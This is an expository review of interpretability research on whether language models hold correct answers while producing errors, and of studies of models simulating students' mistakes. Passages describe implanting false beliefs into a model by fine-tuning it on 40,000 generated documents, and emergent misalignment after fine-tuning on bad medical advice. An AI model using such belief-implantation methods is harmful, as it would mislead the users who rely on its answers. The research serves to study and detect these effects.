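In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on eleven of the question sets, comparing Mamba with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Mamba is a recurrent network, which reads text by updating a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. On the easy-to-hard test, a simple probe reached an average AUROC of 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer.

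The question sets differ in a way the averages don't show. For language inference, Mamba's answers as Bob agreed with the truth as well as its answers as Alice did (0.86 for both). It had hardly learned Bob's error on the hard questions, so the probe's 0.87 is little evidence of a correct answer that the model has but doesn't give. The question about hemispheres is a better test of an error that can be made without working out the truth. Mamba's answers as Bob scored 0.65 there and the probe scored 0.90, so the finding doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

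### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues had studied a related question earlier in 2023, mostly with base models that had not been fine-tuned to play a truthful character. Their prompts contained up to 40 examples with wrong labels and asked for one more label. The wrong labels were consistent, so after "tomato: sport" and "garlic: sport", a model that follows the pattern will label "beet" as a sport too.

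The researchers used the logit lens instead of training a probe. The logit lens applies the model's own final step to the activations from a middle layer, converting them into a prediction. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the right answer is already in the form the model uses to produce its output.

Predictions generally became more accurate from layer to layer after correct examples, but after wrong examples they improved similarly at first and then got worse. In GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy in the two cases diverged at about the 14th layer on nearly every task. Its average accuracy was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. Switching off the layers after the 16th raised accuracy after wrong examples to 47.7% and lowered accuracy after correct examples only slightly, to 64.0%.

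They traced part of the damage to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in the later layers attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and made those labels more likely. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong prompts, averaged over 14 datasets, with little loss after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely helped.

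This causal result counts against the idea that a model produces an error by altering the right answer. To copy "sport", an attention head has to match beet with tomato and garlic, but it doesn't need the label "vegetable". The right label was partly available in the middle layers, but the copying overrode it. However, the errors here were arbitrary labels in the prompt, and a model may handle an error it learned from millions of pages quite differently.

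### Truth signals in role-play

More recent studies look for the correct answer inside assistants playing characters with false beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model play Darwin and 14 other historical characters, then applied truth probes to false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

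On a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The false beliefs started well above 0, probably because they sound plausible, but role-play hardly moved them towards the score of true statements.

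The models' behaviour matched the probe results. When the researchers had a model state one of these false beliefs and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it maintained the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims.

Deeper training had larger effects. One method trains the model to follow a written account of the character's outlook and to reflect on itself in character. It raised the probe's scores for the false beliefs by 0.12 in Llama, which then defended those beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, scores for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Training can therefore change which claims a probe classifies as true, although ordinary role-play mostly doesn't.

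These results depend on the probe measuring truth, which is doubtful for many probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three assistants, half of them true and half false answers given while role-playing someone like a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight probes they took from earlier work separated the two halves fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama. But the true answers all followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role-play prompt.

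The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, though two stayed close to 0.9. In a further test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed the instruction as well as whether it was true.

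A new probe, trained partly on examples where the instructions called for the false answer, scored 0.976 on the role-play test. The correct answer was therefore still present inside these models while they played people who deny it, and many probes were poor at detecting it. The study kept only questions that the assistants answered correctly when they weren't playing a role, so it can't show what happens when a model never had the right answer.

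The results also strengthen the case for the quirky models. A probe that detected only the likely or expected answer would have matched Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the best probes didn't.

### When the false answer is the common one

The training loss doesn't reward truth, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a next-token predictor has a truth signal because it helps prediction, since true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, two claims from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false claims were scattered at random. Joshi and colleagues' groups of truthful and untruthful writers would produce the same pattern.

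Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial texts, each stating one fact about each of two subjects. In a fixed share of the texts both facts are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised the correct facts can check whether the first fact is correct and use the result to predict the second. If there are very many possible facts, this lowers its loss on the second fact by the entropy of the choice between correct and random texts, which is 1 bit when half the texts are correct and 0.72 bits when 80% are. The transformers first memorised the facts and later developed a linear truth signal.

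In this setup, the "true" fact about a subject is the one that appears most often in training. The model compares what a text states with what it has memorised, and an internal signal marks whether they match. If everyone who wrote the training text shared an error, the model would memorise that error and the signal would mark it as a match. A truth probe would then classify the error as true, and the model might not represent the correct answer at all.

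Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained false facts into models that had already learned the true ones. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat a false claim as true, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. For most claims, standard truth probes then classified the false version as true and the original as false.

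Models trained on false claims kept asserting most of them even when researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. But the correct answer was sometimes still present. A Qwen model trained to hold that cakes should be baked at 450°F noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F. Claims that contradict basic science were less robust. A model trained to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

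In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any linear probe could separate the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes on all the topics except the one they were testing. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they failed on the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. The model had no true version of those events to replace.

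When the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than falsehood. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed.

Slocum and colleagues also found that a persuasive prompt alone could make standard probes classify a false claim as true, although the model abandoned the claim under pressure. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, prompts had little effect on the truth signal. The difference may come from the prompts, since Slocum's contained arguments for the claim and Sturgeon's only described a character. Even when a probe classifies an error as true, the model may still contain the right answer.

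### The missing experiment

All these models had a chance to learn the truth, from pretraining, from Alice or from both. To find out whether a model must contain the right answer to reproduce an error, researchers would need to train one from scratch only on data from people who share the error.

Subtraction would be a good place to start. Researchers would train one small model only on answers from pupils who take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. They would train a second on answers from those pupils and from others who subtract correctly, and each pupil's earlier answers would show which kind of pupil is writing. They would then train probes to detect the correct answer, 57, in both models while the models write 63.

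The first model would show how well a probe can work out the correct answer from the digits and the wrong answer alone. If the probe found 57 equally well in both models, its success would not show whether the second model had computed it. Problems with long chains of borrowing would make the comparison more informative, because the correct answer is then hard to derive from the child's answer with a simple formula.

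If the second model did contain the right answer, a causal test could show whether the model used that answer to produce the wrong one. Researchers could replace the internal representation of 57 with that of 58, taken from another problem, and leave the digits of 82 and 25 unchanged. A model that adds 6 to the right answer would write 64, while one that runs the faulty procedure would still write 63. Removing the representation should likewise eliminate the error in the model that adds 6 but not in the one that runs the faulty procedure.

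The test needs two controls. First, the same change should turn 57 into 58 when the model is continuing a correct pupil's work. If it doesn't, the researchers may have changed the wrong thing. Second, an equally large change in a random direction should have much less effect, as removing random heads did in Halawi and colleagues' study.

A model trained on old text could extend the experiment to errors that people really shared. Several such models already exist. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie's base model gave the best probabilities on its questions about Talkie's period, ahead of models trained mainly on later text.

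Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date give less clear evidence than models trained on an artificial corpus. Later text can slip into the training data, so *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model with questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Writers of the time also disagreed, and by 1913 some physicists had given up the aether, so a model trained on the physics writing of the time could have learned both views.

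Researchers could train a truth probe on facts that people of the period had right, such as the capitals of countries, and then apply it to an error that almost nobody disputed. If Ravfogel and colleagues' account holds outside their artificial world, the probe should classify the error as true.

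## Asking a capable model to make a less able person's mistakes

Asking an assistant that subtracts perfectly to play a child who writes 63 instead of 57 is one way to test whether a model can keep behaving like that child. Finding 57 with a probe inside a model that writes 63 wouldn't show this. Trainee teachers already practise on such simulated pupils, and developers use them to test tutoring software, so there is a good deal of evidence on how the imitation fails.

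### The competence paradox

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a model trained to be good at almost everything to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a language model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its reasoning even when the prompt asks for a novice.

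A simulated student is meant to apply its misconception wherever it is relevant, make mistakes that follow from what it is supposed to know, and perform at its assumed level on everything else. A simulated child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column should answer 63 to 82 − 25 and 73 to 92 − 25, explain both answers by that method, and still get 87 − 25 right.

The paper contains no experiments, and a model's inability to unknow things doesn't mean it will fail to imitate someone who knows less. Yuan and colleagues mention that human experts can feign ignorance to make a learner explain something. Yudkowsky's actress does much the same. She needs the other person's procedure and has to keep using it when her own would give a better answer.

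### Getting answers wrong on request

Some models answer almost every question correctly even when told to make mistakes. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 100 school word problems, a detailed description of a pupil who struggles with mathematics, and an instruction to make realistic mistakes. In another condition, each model also checked whether its answer fitted the role, then revised it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

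| Model | No role | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When imitating a weak pupil, the reasoning model o1 showed noticeably different working than when imitating a strong one, but it reached the same correct answers.

These models date from 2024, so their individual figures are weak evidence about current ones. Claude's fall to 27% shows that a strong model can hold back right answers, but not that it made the mistakes a pupil would make, which the researchers weren't trying to test. The percentages measure only whether the final number was right, so a model could score 27% by changing digits at random. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much the weak pupil's working differed from the strong pupil's, but neither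 measure compares the models with real pupils.

### What feedback reveals

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) describes a test that a model can't pass by making random mistakes. Suppose a child has written 63 for 82 − 25. A teacher might explain that when the bottom digit is larger, you have to borrow from the next column. Or the teacher might misdiagnose the mistake and explain how to line up the columns, or just say that the answer is wrong.

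Of the three kinds of feedback, only the explanation of borrowing supplies the knowledge the child lacks. After the other two, a child with this misconception should mostly keep the answer, object, get confused or try another wrong answer. If a model has matched the answer 63 without using a faulty procedure, it has no misconception that would make its response depend on the kind of feedback. Any of the three can prompt it to solve the problem correctly.

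The Selective Flip Score measures the difference. Let F_T be the rate at which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after feedback that targets its misconception, F_M the rate after feedback about a different misconception, and F_G the rate after a bare statement that the answer is wrong. Then

Selective Flip Score = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2

The score is 1 for a student who always corrects the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 for one who corrects it equally often whatever the teacher says. Do and colleagues tested seven assistants with 4 to 120 billion parameters. The table gives results for five of them on arithmetic problems with known faulty rules.

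| Model | Targeted feedback | Feedback on another misconception | "Wrong" only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14, even on a second set of problems or with a prompt that encouraged it to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The small positive scores are also flattering. The formula can be rewritten as

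(F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G)/2

For Llama 3.3 70B, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.08, so most of its score comes from correcting itself more often after a detailed explanation than after a bare "wrong". Little of it depends on whether the explanation fitted the misconception.

The models usually explained their corrections rather than just deferring to the teacher, and sometimes the explanation suggested that the correction hadn't come from the feedback. In one case, the reasoning version of Qwen3 received feedback about the wrong misconception but still corrected its answer, on the grounds that absolute values cannot be negative. Only the targeted feedback, which it hadn't seen in that run, mentioned this idea, so the model had apparently solved the problem on its own.

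The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to infer the misconception from a single mistake, which can fit several rules. In another condition, Do and colleagues had each model explain the wrong answer before it received any feedback. Several of the stronger models wrote coherent explanations that, according to an automated judge, matched the intended misconception, but they abandoned these explanations as soon as the teacher replied. So for these models, at least, failure to work out the misconception is not the main problem.

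Do and colleagues report no score for real students, who may also respond to irrelevant feedback, so it's unclear how close to 1 a good simulator's score should be. But a child who has never learned to borrow would find the right answer less than 95% of the time after hearing only that 63 is wrong.

### Training a simulator to keep its error

Training produced the selective corrections that prompting had not. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on invented replies in which the student corrected the answer only after targeted feedback. Qwen3 4B gained 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.447 and 0.090.

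They then applied reinforcement learning. After targeted feedback, a correction earned a reward of 1 and a failure to correct earned −1. After the other two kinds, a correction earned −0.5 and anything else earned 0.5. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

(2F_T − 1)/3 + (0.5 − F_M)/3 + (0.5 − F_G)/3

The constants cancel, leaving exactly two thirds of the Selective Flip Score, so a model that increases its reward also increases its score. Models improved further in this stage, and those trained on one set of problems also improved on the other.

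These gains are strong evidence that a capable model can behave selectively, but weaker evidence that the trained models hold the misconception. A model could know the right answer throughout, judge whether the teacher's explanation fits the mistake, and correct its answer only if it does. One test would be to ask the model for 92 − 25 after it has defended 63. A student with the misconception would answer 73, but the score doesn't include this kind of follow-up.

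### Competence leakage

Lessons with human teachers test a simulated student harder than one round of feedback does. Xu and colleagues studied recordings of trainee and practising teachers working with simulated pupils, including the third-grader who gets 351 for 325 − 74. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and got wrong. According to his profile, the third-grader knew his subtraction facts up to 20 but would not learn to borrow, however well the teacher explained it.

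Competence leakage occurs when a simulated pupil shows knowledge or skill that its profile rules out. In knowledge leakage, the pupil solves a problem it should get wrong. In metacognition leakage, it recognises or learns from a mistake it should be unaware of. For example, when a teacher offered a hint, the third-grader replied that he had probably gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, which a child who still had the misconception could hardly have said.

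The study covers 3,339 pupil utterances in 130 transcripts. Xu and colleagues chose these transcripts because each contained at least one departure from the profile, so they can't show how common departures are in general. Knowledge leakage made up 67% of the departures in the subtraction lessons, 55% in a fifth-grade science lesson and 37% in a first-grade addition lesson. Metacognition leakage made up another 8% to 12%. Some departures went the other way, as when the third-grader said he didn't know the answer to 120 − 70, although his procedure gives 150.

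Xu and colleagues then returned to moments where GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence and tested whether it and other models would do so again. On the subtraction cases, GPT-5.3-chat broke its profile 61.7% of the time when it was given only the teacher's question, 88% to 90% (depending on the format) when it was also given the earlier conversation, and 70% when it generated its own side of the lesson again.

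Part of this increase may come from how the researchers chose the cases. GPT-5.3-chat had originally failed with that conversation in its context, so restoring the conversation also restores the conditions of the failure. But most of the other models also did worse with the conversation than without it, which the choice of cases explains less easily. The pupil's earlier replies may also contribute, because if they already sounded too clever, a model that continues the text consistently will too.

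More capable models generally relapsed less. This seems to conflict with Do and colleagues' results, in which the models most likely to correct themselves without help had the lowest scores, partly because the score subtracts F_G. The instructions probably account for much of the difference, since capable models are good at following detailed instructions. Xu's profiles spelled out the faulty procedure and did not allow the pupil to learn a better one, while Do's prompt left the model to infer the misconception.

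Extra reasoning didn't help in either study when the model had a teacher to respond to. On isolated questions, GPT-5.5 relapsed slightly less with high reasoning effort than without reasoning, but it relapsed more when the conversation was included. The reasoning version of Qwen3 corrected itself slightly more often than the ordinary version. Longer reasoning may give a model more time to find the right answer, but neither study tested this explanation.

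### Simulated programming errors

Programming offers a larger record of real mistakes for comparison. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, used 74,080 different faulty programs that students on an introductory course had submitted for 37 problems. They asked five models to write programs for the same problems, each with exactly one logic error, and measured how many edits separated each model-written program from the most similar student program.

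Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistently close to the students, averaging about 16 edits away under its best prompt. GPT-5 averaged more than 80 under every prompt. All the models were further from the students on problems with more submissions, which the researchers took as a sign of difficulty.

Two of the researchers then judged 205 student programs and 196 by Claude without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of Claude's programs for students' work and rated Claude's errors more plausible than the students', at 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78. The 83.7% would mean little if the judges attributed nearly every program to a student, and Keramati and colleagues don't report how often they correctly identified the students' programs.

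The second figure arises because Claude's errors looked like textbook examples. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of them, compared with 24.9% of the students' errors. Only 7.1% of Claude's errors fitted none of the named categories, compared with 28.3% of the students', often because a student's whole approach was wrong or several slips occurred together. The researchers describe the model as an idealized novice. Some of the tidiness comes from the prompt, which asked for a single error per program.

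A predictor that expected Claude's mixture of errors would assign the miscellaneous category about a quarter of its true probability, so it would incur about 2 extra bits of loss each time a student's error fell into that category. Nobody judging programs one at a time would notice the mismatch, because an error can be plausible without being well predicted.

### Predicting which questions students find hard

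Exam boards normally find out how hard a question is by trying it on students. A model that could predict students' mistakes should be able to estimate the difficulty without a trial. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave over 20 models questions from medical, English and college admission tests, together with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. They compared the models' estimates with real students' results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

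The average correlation was 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were, and they agreed with one another more than with the students.

When Li and colleagues had models take the tests as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the mathematics questions fell from 92.4% to 91.4%. The researchers call this the curse of knowledge. But their instructions deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, so the models had less information than Xu's simulated pupils.

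Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, got much better predictions with a different method. They had models answer 631 multiple-choice questions from the US national mathematics assessment as a whole class of students, with 25% of the class at the lowest of four levels, 35% at the second, 25% at the third and 15% at the highest. They used the share of the class that answered each question correctly as its predicted success rate. The predicted rates correlated with real success rates at up to 0.75 for fourth-graders, 0.76 for eighth-graders and 0.82 for twelfth-graders.

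The two studies used different questions and different kinds of correlation, so 0.82 and 0.28 aren't directly comparable. But asking directly for the difficulty also worked poorly in Acquaye's study, which suggests that the simulated answers helped. Li and colleagues saw a smaller gain when they averaged each model's difficulty ratings over several student roles, with GPT-5's correlation rising from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to random variation averaging out, which may also have improved the simulated classes.

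Acquaye and colleagues also found that models weaker at mathematics made better predictions, as the competence paradox would suggest. Gemma 3 27B solved 83% of the questions and had a correlation of 0.72 for eighth-graders, while Qwen2.5 32B solved 93% and had a correlation of 0.62. But being weaker at mathematics wasn't enough, since Llama 3 8B solved only 81% and had a correlation of 0.44, well below the 0.58 of a small Qwen model that solved 93%.

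A success rate also doesn't show which wrong answers students choose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) examined this without role-play. For 3,202 four-option questions, it compared the probability models gave each wrong option with the number of students who chose it. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.37. When a model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between about half and 59% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

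Models therefore have some information about which mistakes tempt people, even when nobody asks them to act as students. This information need not come from models and students following the same procedure, since both can choose a wrong option because it closely resembles the right one.

### Missing or suppressed

Simulated students might fail because the models never learned people's faulty procedures from next-token prediction, or because they learned the procedures but post-training suppresses them. All the role-play studies used assistants, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparisons of base models with assistants on other tasks provide some evidence.

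The largest study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychological experiments. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was widest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and it was wider in newer models. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

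Post-training has this effect at least partly by changing which answers models favour. Binz and colleagues found that models guessed people's responses correctly less often after post-training. If post-training had only made the models more certain of their answers, their most likely answers would have stayed the same, and they would have guessed correctly as often as before.

A suitable prompt does not bring the lost predictions back either. Shapira and colleagues tried ten wordings on the bargaining and negotiation games, including instructions to predict what a human would do and to act as a naive or emotional player. The base model still won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants were worse at playing the human user in conversation. A model trained specifically for that role did better.

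This is good evidence that post-training suppresses something, but it doesn't show that base models have everything a simulator needs. The average gap in the psychological experiments was only 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Centaur, trained on millions of human choices, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training data. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that base models lack at least as much ability to predict human behaviour as post-training takes away. The gains that *StudentSim* made from individual students' records also suggest that base models lack some of what a simulator needs.

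Information about the person made almost no difference even to base models' predictions. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, education and clinical diagnoses to the prompt, the predictions changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The result held in experiments on development, where children and adults are known to behave differently. Suppression by post-training can't explain this, because base models have had none. But the details may have been redundant, because the model also saw the person's earlier responses in the same session.

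For arithmetic misconceptions, the problem seems to be mainly that models' ability to reproduce the errors is suppressed. The stronger models in Do's study could write out the faulty reasoning, and a few thousand invented replies were enough to make much smaller models defend it. Liu and colleagues likewise taught assistants faulty procedures from worked steps. For the disorderly programs that real beginners write, the models more likely lack the process that produces them, since even a model asked for mistakes produced tidy ones.

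A direct test would give a base model Do's three kinds of feedback in a lesson transcript and compare its probability of a correction with that of the same model after post-training. If the base model kept 63 unless the teacher explained borrowing, post-training would be the cause of the switch to 57 after every kind of feedback. If the base model also switched every time, the result would be harder to interpret, because many written lessons are invented by teachers, and the pupils in them tend to understand after one hint. A base model might predict such lessons perfectly and still predict real children poorly, so the comparison would need transcripts of real lessons.
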